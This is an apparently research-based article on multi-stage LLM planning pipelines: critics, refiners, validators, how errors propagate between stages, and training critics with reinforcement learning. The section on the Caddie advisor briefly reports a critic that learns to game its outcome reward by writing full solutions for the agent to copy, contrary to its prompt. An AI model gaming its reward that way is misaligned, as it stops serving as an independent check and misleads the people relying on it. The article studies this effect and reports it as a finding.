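Sun and colleagues tested the comparison step separately. GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether two questions meant the same thing in 93.5% of 600 pairs, many of which differed only in a detail such as ascending or descending order. They conclude that the weak point is translating the code back into a question.

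An agent can safely try out a fare search, but to try an action with lasting effects it needs a test copy of the system or a way to undo the action. A run can also reach the goal but break a rule on the way. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* ends an episode as soon as an agent attempts an action whose preconditions do not hold, because such an action could be unsafe or illegal in real use.

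### Which constraints to write as code

A program can check a constraint if its terms are exact and the necessary data are available. The €600 limit meets both conditions. The rule for the museum visit is just as simple, but the program needs current opening hours, so the designer has to connect the program to a reliable source. A request for a "central" hotel is less exact. The designer could define "central" as within a kilometre of the museum, but the traveller may have meant near the station or the old town.

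Other requests cannot be adequately defined in code. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) objects that LLM-Modulo depends on formal checkers, which may not exist for questions of emotion or ethics, and suggests using a language model's judgement for these. Kambhampati and colleagues also let models judge style and preferences, though without any guarantee.

Many tasks need both a program's checks and the judgment of a reader or language-model critic. Lee and colleagues asked models to hide a coded message in a poem or story. A program could check that the code words appeared in the right order and were far enough apart, and with its help Mind Evolution solved 87% of the test problems used for development. One poem that passed consists largely of lines beginning "I like to walk", and a reader or critic would have to judge whether it is a good poem.

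Language models can also help write the checks. Gundawar and colleagues found that checkers written by GPT-4-Turbo needed only small corrections, mostly to syntax and function calls, to work as well as the benchmarks' own. But a model that overlooks opening hours when it plans may also overlook them when it lists the rules, so a person should review the list. The same code can check every later plan, so the review needs to be repeated only when the rules change.

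The programs can run before the critic and pass it their findings. The critic can then concentrate on what the programs don't cover, such as whether the day is too full, but it should not be able to overrule a failed budget check. If a preference is too vague for the programs or the critic to judge, the agent can ask the traveller.

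## How errors pass from one stage to the next

A later stage can correct an earlier mistake only if it has the information to detect the mistake and is allowed to change the plan. A refiner that has the museum's opening hours can move a Monday visit, but it receives the plan only if the critic flags a problem. The table applies both conditions to nine kinds of error, with most examples taken from the weekend trip.

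| Error | Example | Where it enters | First stage that could catch it | Evidence that stage needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread situation | The system records the return date as Sunday instead of Monday | The description that all stages share | Actor | The traveller's original message |
| Missing candidate | All three plans visit the museum on Monday | Actor | Critic | The opening hours |
| Malformed output | A plan lists four subgoals instead of three | Any stage | A program that reads the output | The required format and the permitted names |
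| False acceptance | The critic passes a flight that lands after the front desk closes | Critic | Refiner, if the flag is yes | The landing time and the desk's hours |
| Wrong ranking | The critic puts the €630 plan first | Critic | Refiner, if the flag is yes | All the candidates, their prices and the budget |
| Ignored critique | The refiner leaves the museum on Monday | Refiner | A check of the final plan | The critique and the final plan |
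| New fault added in revision | The refiner switches to the late flight to save money | Refiner | A check of the final plan | The facts the critic had |
| Plan overtaken by events | The flight sells out | After planning | The agent, before it books | Current availability |
| No valid plan | No flight and hotel fit the budget | The task itself | Actor | Current prices, and an option to refuse |

When the critic accepts a faulty plan, the mistake is hard to correct because the same reply usually sets the refinement flag to "no", so the plan doesn't reach the refiner. In SGA-ACR, the refiner's mistakes reach the game agent because nothing checks the final plan. If the description shared by all three stages is wrong, the pipeline can produce a plan that fails even when every stage works correctly.

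Malformed output is the easiest error to detect, because a program can check for it without judgement, but it can stop a system completely. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, in which a model first has to name a set number of agents in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model, format errors caused 52.9% of the failures on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and 57.4% of those on a set of maths problems. *MASLab* examined this case because its results were unusual, so these rates are not typical.

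*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines how often these and other errors occur in seven frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. Six expert annotators helped sort the failures on more than 200 tasks into 14 types. The table gives the five types closest to the errors above.

| Failure type | Share of recorded failures (%) | Closest error in a planning pipeline |
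|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8 | Malformed output, or a broken constraint |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1 | False acceptance |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8 | Misread situation |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 | Ignored critique |
| Withholding information | 0.8 | Facts lost between stages |

The shares are only a rough guide, because the systems were not planning pipelines and ran models from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Common failures are also not necessarily the most harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which reprints these frequencies, applied the taxonomy to agents running newer models and found that incorrect verification best distinguished unsuccessful runs from successful ones.

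### A faulty plan that skips the refiner

Fan and colleagues also logged case (b), a moment between cases (a) and (c) above, in which several of these errors occur in one round of planning. According to the critic's comments, the player has wood, stone, a wooden pickaxe and a wooden sword, and can see a tree and a cow.

The actor makes the first mistake. Its plan A contains four subgoal names instead of three and lists "collect_wood" twice. It also leaves out a comma, so a program that split the plan at the commas would read "collect_wood make_wood_sword" as a single subgoal, which doesn't exist. Plans A and C also include making a wooden sword, which the player already has.

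The critic's prompt forbids duplicates within a plan, but the critic comments on only three of plan A's four subgoals and does not mention the repetition. It then contradicts itself about the inventory, writing that defeating a zombie is infeasible because the player has no sword, but adding in brackets that the sword is in the inventory, "so this is feasible". It makes the same mistake with the pickaxe needed to collect stone.

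The order in which the critic gives its verdict and evidence may have contributed. In case (b), it gives each verdict first and then looks for evidence. In case (c), it lists the prerequisites, marks each as present or missing, and then gives the verdict. Its comments on the inventory are consistent in that case. Two logs are too few to establish the cause, but a designer could easily require the critic to give its evidence first.

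The critic then ranks plan B first and sets the flag to "no", so the plan skips the refiner. This is the possible false "no" described in the section on revision, where the plan for two stone tools has no step for placing a table.

If the plan omits placing a table, no later part of the planner can correct it before the next round of planning. The subgoal tracker does not check whether the plan makes sense, and it gives no extra reward for placing a table because that step isn't in the plan.

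The game agent can still make up for the missing step. In another log, an agent with the subgoals of making a stone pickaxe and a stone sword gathered two pieces of wood and built a table on its own. It had learned to do this through training, so the recovery depends on the agent's skill and not on the pipeline. A booking agent that followed its instructions literally would carry out the faulty plan.

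Simple programs could have caught most of these errors. One program could reject duplicate subgoal names. Another could compare each subgoal's preconditions with the inventory and the visible objects, which the planner already receives as text. The critic's comments are inconsistent about whether there was a table nearby, and this comparison would have settled that too.

### Facts that disappear between stages

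Each stage passes on a conclusion, often without the facts behind it. Suppose the actor copies a hotel price as €130 when the listed price is €170. A critic can spot the mistake if it has the listing, but otherwise it may add up the wrong figures and write that the plan is within budget. A refiner that reads only this comment can't check the price, because the comment doesn't include it.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured this effect in a pipeline for financial reports. One agent extracted figures, the next calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote a narrative, and the last reviewed the text without the sources. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first stage and asked GPT-4o, which also had no sources, to look for suspicious claims at each stage. It detected 72.0% of the altered figures in the extracted data, 60.4% after the calculations, 53.2% in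 the narrative and 50.9% in the reviewed report.

In another experiment, a program compared the numbers with reference data. When it ran after every stage and passed corrections on, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% when it checked only the finished report and 60.7% with no checks. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the check at the end could only detect errors, not correct them, so the two setups differed in more than timing.

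The paper also reports that the check after the narrative stage caught only 10.7% of the errors and describes the rest as nearly irrecoverable. This overstates the problem, because only 24.6% of the errors were still present in the narrative after the earlier checks, so the last check caught a substantial share of what remained. The better-supported finding is that the earliest check caught most of the errors. It caught 75.4%, and all the checks together caught 76.9%. For a travel planner, this supports checking prices and opening hours before the actor's plans reach the critic.

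### Passing internal representations instead of text

Passing text between stages also hides a model's uncertainty. If a model gives Sunday a probability of 60% and Monday 40%, it may write only "Sunday", and the next stage gets no indication that the choice was close. *LatentMAS*, a system from November 2025, avoids converting to text between stages. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* with a planner, critic, refiner and solver in sequence.

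A language model normally turns its internal state into a word, then reads that word as part of its next input. In LatentMAS, the internal state goes back in directly. The system takes the vector h from the model's last layer and converts it to an input vector e:

e = hWₐ

The matrix Wₐ makes h resemble the vectors the model normally receives for words. The system calculates this matrix from the model's existing weights, without further training. After up to 80 such steps, the system copies the model's key-value cache, the intermediate results that each layer stores for everything processed so far. The next agent places this cache in front of its own and continues, and only the solver writes text.

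Zou and colleagues prove that an agent receiving the cache produces the same output as if it had processed the previous agent's output itself. They therefore call the transfer lossless, but it also passes on errors, such as a misread date, unchanged.

The method mainly saves time and computation. Across nine benchmarks of maths, science, commonsense and coding, it used 70.8–83.7% fewer output tokens than the text-based teams and ran about four times as fast. Its accuracy was up to 14.6% higher than the baselines', though the gain was often small.

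| Model | One model alone (%) | Team using text (%) | LatentMAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95.4 | 96.4 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.4 |

These tests had small models answer questions and did not involve plans for an agent to carry out. If the method were used for planning, a validator could not check a budget inside a key-value cache, and a person could not read the critique. Because each layer's cache goes into the matching layer of the next agent, the agents in practice also have to use the same model, which rules out a critic from another developer.

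### Errors that all the stages share

Repeated checks are worth less when the checkers miss the same mistakes. Suppose a share c of invalid plans contain a fault that no critic can detect, for example because every model has learned the same wrong opening hours. Each critic independently misses a share f of the others. The probability that n critics all pass an invalid plan is

c + (1 − c)fⁿ

Suppose all critics miss the same 20% of invalid plans (c = 0.2), and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest (f = 0.125). One critic then passes 30% of invalid plans. Adding a second lowers this to 21%, but adding more cannot lower it below 20%. Two fully independent critics, each with the same 30% error rate, would both pass only 9%.

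Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. For each pair of models, they looked only at multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards that both models got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60 | 33 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3 | 12.7 |

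Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. These shared mistakes directly affect a critic. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

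*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, because models that don't know the answer can all pick the same plausible option, while a plan can go wrong in many more ways. Still, several models could make the same planning error if many websites list the same wrong opening time.

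When agents share a mistake, new evidence can correct it where another agent's opinion might not. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of open models that answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, letting the agents search for information cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly improve results.

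### Why models miss mistakes in their own writing

A model may also fail to correct a mistake that it has the knowledge to recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the error was at the end of the model's own unfinished answer, such as a statement that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, it was in the user's message. Tsui defined the blind spot as

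1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls when the error it must correct is its own rather than the user's. A model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the user made the error and 28% when the error was its own would have a blind spot of 65%, close to the average of 64.5% for 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which suggests that the models could often have corrected the error without new information.

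Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to the many examples in their training data of a model noticing and correcting a mistake. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to late-2026 models that reason before they answer. It also comes from planted errors. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made naturally, they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models could have corrected these mistakes, but may have lacked the knowledge to correct the others.

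The result gives a reason to use a separate critic call even with a single model. A plan in the critic's prompt looks like someone else's text, so the model's blind spot for its own writing does not apply. Tsui makes a similar point about multi-agent systems. But a separate call does not correct wrong facts that the model has learned.

### Review by a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a model's reviews of its own work with reviews by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude in a new session, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

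Two reviews by Claude found 30.0–42.7% of the errors, depending on the run, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 44.7–56.7%. The two Claude reviews also had more of their combined findings in common (52.2%) than the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews did (46.1%).

It is less clear that the benefit came from using a different model. On the 29 pieces with complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, but the difference was not significant. GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer than Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work. The scoring may also have favoured the other models, because a program matched each review to Korean descriptions of the errors, and in the main run 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English.

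Of the reviewer models, Claude scored highest on code and lowest on the tutorials. Reviewers from other companies also raised some false alarms about unfamiliar features, often reporting that a tool did not exist. A critic could reject a valid plan for the same reason, so its prompt should include the list of available tools.

In April 2026, GitHub added cross-model review to its commercial command-line coding agent with a reviewer called Rubber Duck. When a Claude model does the work, a GPT model reviews it. In May, GitHub added the reverse arrangement and upgraded the reviewer of Claude's work from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

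The agent can request a review after drafting a plan, after writing complex code, or after writing tests but before running them. GitHub expects the largest benefit from reviewing plans, because a bad early decision affects everything built on it. In one example, the reviewer noticed that a proposed scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs.

GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take more than 70 steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the reviewer than without it.

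This is encouraging evidence for cross-model review, but it is weak evidence about reviewing plans in particular, because the score combines the effects of reviewing plans, code and tests. The announcement also doesn't give the scores of Sonnet and Opus, so the size of the gap between them is unknown. GitHub ran the test on its own product and reported no comparison with a second Claude model as reviewer, or with GPT-5.4 doing the work alone. As in Song's experiment, the gain could come from the reviewer's greater ability rather than from using a different model.

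### Corrections that have no effect

An accurate critique has no effect if the next stage ignores it. The reviewing agent Rubber Duck, for example, can read the code but not change it. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, it labels each problem as blocking, non-blocking or a suggestion, and the main agent decides how to respond. Letting the main agent decide protects good work from mistaken criticism, but it also allows the agent to dismiss a real problem.

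Singh and Pawar found that agents often failed to use corrections. When a check caught a wrong figure, the next agent dropped it without inserting the correct one 32.7% of the time. The reports had fewer errors but also gaps, and they averaged 3.93 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.44 when the check ran only at the end. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct figure directly into the next agent's prompt.

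Pitre and colleagues studied the same problem in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer and found a failure to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of them. This figure is high partly by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered. It also cannot be compared with the 1.9% for ignored input in the taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, which is a share of all recorded failures and covers much narrower behaviour.

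Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Faulty reasoning was equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%, but the agents held on to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues recommend checking for unresolved objections before the agents settle on an answer.

A planning pipeline could number the critic's objections and require the refiner to name the step that resolves each one. A program can confirm that every objection has a reply, and a validator or a new critic call can then check whether the replies are true. For example, if the refiner claims to have moved the museum visit to Sunday, the program can look up the day in the final plan.

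## Training the stages to work together

Most of the critics described so far are general-purpose models following a prompt. A prompted critic may find a fault but give advice that doesn't fix it, and an actor may fail to use good advice. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of both problems in three text environments: WebShop, ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and TextCraft (making items from Minecraft recipes). Llama-3-8B was the actor, and the table gives its average score out of 100.

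| Critic | Original actor | Actor trained on expert runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| The actor's own model, prompted | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained as a critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

Self-critique lowered the scores of both the original actor and the one trained on expert runs. GPT-4o's critiques raised the original actor's score by 20 points but the trained actor's by only 2, and on WebShop they lowered the trained actor's score from 76.1 to 55.7. Training on expert runs had apparently made the actor worse at using critiques.

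### Critique-RL: accurate first, then helpful

Xi and colleagues distinguish between a critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and its helpfulness, meaning whether its feedback leads to a better revision. In one of their examples, a partly trained critic noticed the error in a maths answer but suggested a poor fix, so the revised answer was also wrong.

Critique-RL (October 2025) trains only the critic, which judges each step of an answer and suggests changes. The actor has already learned to revise its answers in response to critiques, and its weights stay fixed. The first experiments used three rewards based only on the actor's answers.

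| First answer → revised answer | Correctness reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correctness and improvement rewards made the critic too cautious, so the actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but corrected few additional wrong answers. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, so the actor corrected more wrong answers but kept changing right ones to wrong ones.

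An example with invented rates shows how this can happen. Suppose 66% of first answers are right, and an actor told to change its answer corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones. A critic that approves everything leaves accuracy at 66%, while one that rejects everything lowers it to 63%. Yet the second critic receives a higher average correction reward, 0.21 per question compared with 0.13. A critic with accurate verdicts would score higher than either, but none of the three rewards directly measures whether verdicts are accurate.

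Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In stage one, the critic earns 1 when its verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In stage two, the reward is

R = [revised answer is correct] + β · [verdict is correct]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and β sets the weight of the verdict. A penalty also discourages the critic from moving far from its stage-one behaviour. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of maths questions and includes, for comparison, a critic that only imitated example critiques.

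| Questions | No critic (%) | Imitation critic (%) | Critique-RL (%) | Verdicts correct, imitation → Critique-RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 67.6 → 85.2 |
| GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 79.4 → 90.4 |
| AQuA | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.8 | 68.7 → 78.1 |

Adding the critic raised scores by an average of 9.0 points, and by 5.7 points on two sets of questions from outside the training data. The extra model calls alone don't explain the gain, because a directly trained actor scored 56.8% on MATH with a majority vote of 12 answers, compared with 58.4% for one answer, one critique and one revision.

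Both stages improved accuracy. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the full method scored 48.6% on MATH, compared with 45.9% for stage one alone and 47.6% for stage two alone. Skipping stage one lowered the score by only one percentage point, probably because stage two also rewards correct verdicts.

The critic helped stronger actors less. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 79.1% to 80.3% on 500 MATH questions. On TheoremQA, a harder set of science and finance questions, it raised a reasoning model's score from 21.6% to 30.4%. But the imitation critic raised the same model's score to 29.8%, even though only 24% of that critic's verdicts were right, so most of the gain may have come from having a second attempt.

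Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, rewarded the critic for helpfulness alone. The actor wrote five revisions for each critique, and the reward was the share that a judge model preferred to the original answer, with ties counting as half. With a LLaMA-2-7B critic, revisions scored 81.1% by this measure in tests judged by GPT-4, up from 70.8% before training. Training the critic on a judge's opinion of the critiques themselves reached only 72.3%, so a critique that looks good to a judge may not help the actor. The tests included dialogue and summaries, where most drafts can be improved and a right-or-wrong verdict matters less than in maths.

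### Critique-Guided Improvement: teaching the actor to use advice

Critique-Guided Improvement (March 2025), the method from *The Lighthouse of Language*, trains both the critic and the actor. At each step, the actor proposes five actions. The critic assesses each action's feasibility, efficiency and contribution to the task, grades it from "Excellent" to "Very Poor", and suggests a revision. The actor then uses the critiques to write the final action, so it also serves as the refiner.

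To produce the trained critic in this section's first table, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write critiques while it could see an expert's solution to the task. They kept only the critiques from runs that succeeded, then trained Llama-3-8B to write similar ones without seeing the expert's solution.

The actor then learns over three rounds:

1. The actor attempts tasks with the critic's help.
2. The system keeps the successful runs and extracts critique-and-revision pairs, each consisting of the situation, the critiques and the action the actor finally took.
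3. Training starts again from the original model, using the new runs and pairs, expert runs and some general conversations.

The system has to collect new pairs in each round because training changes the actor's mistakes. Suppose that early in training, a travel-planning agent keeps scheduling museum visits for Mondays, when the museums are closed. Training on the pairs from this round teaches it to respond to critiques about opening hours. Once it stops making that mistake, its main fault might be booking flights that land too late, and the old pairs contain no examples of how to use advice about arrival times.

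The pairs were the most valuable part of the training data. In the first round, leaving them out lowered the average score from 68.5 to 50.4. The next table compares the final system with an actor that trained for three rounds on its own successful runs, without a critic.

| Environment | Original actor | Trained on its own successes | Critique-Guided Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 13.5 | 78.2 | 76.2 |
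| ScienceWorld | 14.5 | 41.4 | 78.4 |
| TextCraft | 10.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |

The critic did not help on WebShop, where the simpler training did slightly better. The ScienceWorld gain is by far the largest but may be inflated because, according to the paper, the 350 training tasks came from that benchmark's test set. In all three environments, critiques changed the actor's choice most often in the first fifth of a task, which suggests that critiques are most useful before the agent commits to an approach.

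The critic doesn't change during the three rounds, so its advice could also become outdated. ECHO, a 2026 method that Polezhaev and colleagues describe, addresses this by training the critic alongside the agent.

### Natural Language Actor-Critic: removing the critique after training

In Natural Language Actor-Critic (December 2025), one model plays all three roles during training, and the actor learns to manage without the other two. For each action:

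1. The actor proposes an action.
2. The critic predicts in a few sentences what will happen next, then states whether the action is the best choice and, if not, how to improve it.
3. The refiner writes a revised action.
4. Training makes the actor more likely to produce the revised action when it sees only the original situation.

The loss in step 4 is −log π(a′ | s), where s is the situation and a′ is the revised action. The critique doesn't appear in the loss, so the actor has to learn to choose the better action without seeing a critique.

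In one example, an online shop's customer wants to exchange a couple of items, and the agent is about to change the first. The critic predicts that a later change will fail because the shop allows only one modification per order. The revised action is to ask whether the customer wants any other changes before going ahead.

The critic's predictions improve through a verbal version of the value update described in the first section. After the agent acts, the model takes the real result, predicts what will follow, and combines the two into one description. The critic then learns to write that description without being given the result. Because each update needs only one recorded step, the method can reuse old data.

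Hong and colleagues compared the method with PPO and GRPO, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also tested a version that sampled several actions and trained on the one the critic rated highest, instead of revising an action. The customer-service agents trained only on retail tasks. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Model and task | PPO | GRPO | Selection instead of revision | Full method |
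|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Twenty Questions | 17.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retail service | 31 | 32 | 29 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, airline service | 14 | 11 | 19 | 22 |
| QwQ-32B, Twenty Questions | 24.0 | 25.6 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| QwQ-32B, retail service | 52 | 49 | 51 | 56 |
| QwQ-32B, airline service | 41 | 39 | 36 | 43 |

The paper's main reported gain, 30% over standard reinforcement learning, matches the results for the smaller model. With QwQ-32B, the gain over the better standard algorithm was 25% on Twenty Questions but only 8% on retail service. Revision beat selection in every comparison, most clearly on retail service with the smaller model. A numerical critic predicted the agent's rewards more accurately than the verbal critic, but it was trained specifically to predict them.

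Because one model played every role, training also made it worse at following the critic and refiner prompts, and eventually its score collapsed to zero in every run. The researchers stopped training before this happened. A penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the collapse but barely improved the final scores.

After training, only the actor remains, and it acts without critique or revision. This saves model calls, but nobody can read a critique before the agent acts, and no later stage can supply a fact that has changed since training, such as a museum's new opening hours.

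*ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses a critic and refiner only in training. The critic scores each step from 0 to 10, and if the score is 3 or lower, the agent goes back and takes a revised step. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-8B scored 29.5% after this training and 23.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A version that went back more often scored 19.1%, so too much intervention can be harmful in training as well.

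### Advisors trained on task outcomes

Caddie, the method that Polezhaev and colleagues published in October 2026, trains a critic to advise an agent whose weights stay fixed. It doesn't grade the critic's verdicts or need example critiques. The system pauses the agent at a random step, and the critic writes 16 different pieces of advice for that same situation. The agent then finishes the task once with each piece. Advice i earns a reward Rᵢ of 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and training uses the advantage

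Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so the successful advice gets an advantage of +1.73 and the rest −0.58. Training makes the successful advice more likely. If all 16 attempts end the same way, the system discards the group because it shows nothing about which advice was better.

Once the advisor is trained, the agent decides when to ask it for help, up to three times per task. The next table gives results on MuSiQue questions for a Qwen3-4B advisor that was trained with a Qwen3-4B agent. The agents searched either 20 supplied passages or Wikipedia.

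| Agent | Passages: no advisor (%) | Passages: Kimi K3 as prompted advisor (%) | Passages: Caddie (%) | Wikipedia: no advisor → Caddie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 46.9 | 10.4 → 21.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 19.9 → 20.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 41.1 | 55.9 | 26.7 → 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 30.2 | 51.0 | 20.1 → 26.3 |

The advisor helped agents it had not trained with, including much larger ones. With supplied passages, it raised the three new agents' scores by 9 to 13 points. With Wikipedia, only Kimi K3 clearly benefited. Kimi K3 did worse when prompted to advise itself, so the small advisor's training mattered more than the larger model's general ability.

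The Wikipedia-trained advisor also raised the average score of both agents tested on three new kinds of task. For example, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 50.3% to 58.1% on retail service, though some gains were small. The advisor trained on supplied passages lowered the same agent's score on a web-search test from 48.8% to 44.5%. These tests had only 20 to 64 tasks each.

An advisor can become outdated when its agent learns the task. Direct training on MuSiQue with supplied passages raised the Qwen3-4B agent's score from 21.6% to 49.7%. The original advisor then added only 2 points, probably because the agent no longer made many of the mistakes the advisor had learned to correct. A new advisor, trained with the improved agent, raised the score to 63.6%.

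Rewarding outcomes can also train the critic to do the actor's job. On maths problems, the advisor learned to write full solutions for the agent to copy, since a correct solution earns the maximum reward. Although it is prompted not to complete the task, some of its customer-service advice names the exact function to call and the values to enter. Such advice can help the agent, but it is no longer an independent check on the agent's plan.

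### Choosing what to train

| Method | What it trains | Main training signal | Extra calls in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-RL | Critic | Correct verdicts, then correct revisions | A critique and a revision |
| Critique-Guided Improvement | Critic, then actor | GPT-4's critiques and successful runs | Critiques of five candidate actions and a final choice at every step |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | One model in all roles | Observed results and its own revised actions | None |
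| ProCeedRL | Actor | Task success, including runs with revised steps | None |
| Caddie | Critic | Task success after advice | Up to three requests for advice |

Training a separate critic is the practical option when the agent is a proprietary model whose weights the designer can't change. Otherwise, training the agent directly may be enough. On MuSiQue with supplied passages, the directly trained Qwen3-4B agent scored slightly higher than the original agent with its advisor (49.7% versus 46.9%) and needed no extra calls.

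The experiments tested critiques of answers and single actions, not rankings of whole plans like those in SGA-ACR. A validator could supply both of Critique-RL's rewards for whole plans by checking whether the critic judged the first plan correctly and whether the revised plan is valid. But any rule missing from the validator would also be missing from the critic's training.

Caddie's method is harder to apply to a booking agent because training must restart the task from the same point 16 times, which would require a test copy of the booking system.

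## What each stage adds, and what it costs

A pipeline that keeps its critic and refiner after training makes extra model calls every time it plans. Researchers can measure what a stage contributes by removing it and seeing how much worse the results get. They can then weigh that loss against the number of calls saved.

### Removing stages from SGA-ACR

Fan and colleagues trained the Crafter game agent for a million steps with several reduced versions of the planner. The table gives the average score and its standard deviation.

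| Version | Where the final plan comes from | Calls per round | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The critic's first choice, revised if the flag is yes | 2 or 3 | 17.6 ± 1.2 |
| No flag | The refiner, every time | 3 | 16.7 ± 1.1 |
| Actor only | One call that writes one plan | 1 | 15.4 ± 1.4 |
| No refiner | The critic | 2 | 15.3 ± 1.5 |
| Random candidate | One of the actor's plans, picked at random | 1 | 14.0 ± 1.4 |
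| No critic | The refiner, which sees the candidates but no critique | 2 | 13.9 ± 1.3 |

Using the critic and refiner together raised the score much more than using either alone. Compared with picking a candidate at random, adding only the critic raised the score by 1.3 points, and adding only the refiner lowered it by 0.1. Adding both raised it by 2.7 points without the flag and 3.6 with it. The refiner without a critique scored below a single call to the actor, even though it used an extra call and had several plans to work from.

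*ProCrit* (2026) reports a similar result for detecting sarcasm in text and images. When the model rewrote its answers without outside criticism, it was more likely to spoil correct reasoning than to fix errors. Critiques from a separate model consistently helped.

The standard deviations in the Crafter results are large compared with some of the gaps. With n training runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

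√[(s₁² + s₂²)/n]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. As a rough rule, a difference of less than two standard errors could easily be chance. With five runs of each version, for example, the full system's lead over the actor alone (2.2 points) would be 2.7 standard errors. The actor's lead over the refiner without a critic (1.5 points) would be only 1.8, and the benefit of the flag (0.9 points) only 1.2. The results therefore support using a critic and refiner together more strongly than they support the claim that revision without a critique does harm.

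Knowledge of the game mattered at least as much as the number of stages. When Fan and colleagues kept all three stages but removed the subgoal graph and the notes on the game's entities, the score fell to 13.1. A single call with this information scored 15.4.

A refiner may also add little when selection already works well. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) removed parts of a system for solving visual puzzles and found that refinement helped only slightly. A private scratchpad, where the model could reason before answering, helped much more. Each puzzle comes with solved examples that a program can use to test candidates, so refinement helps only if it turns a failing candidate into one that passes.

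### Calls, tokens and delay

Each later stage costs more than the one before it, because it has to read what the earlier stages wrote. Suppose every call reads a shared prompt of P tokens and all the earlier replies, then writes a reply of R tokens. The total for n calls is

nP + R · n(n + 1)/2

The table uses P = 1,500 and R = 500, the limit on replies in SGA-ACR. The delay is for a model that writes 50 tokens per second and takes no time to read. The price is based on GPT-4o's list prices from January 2026, $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

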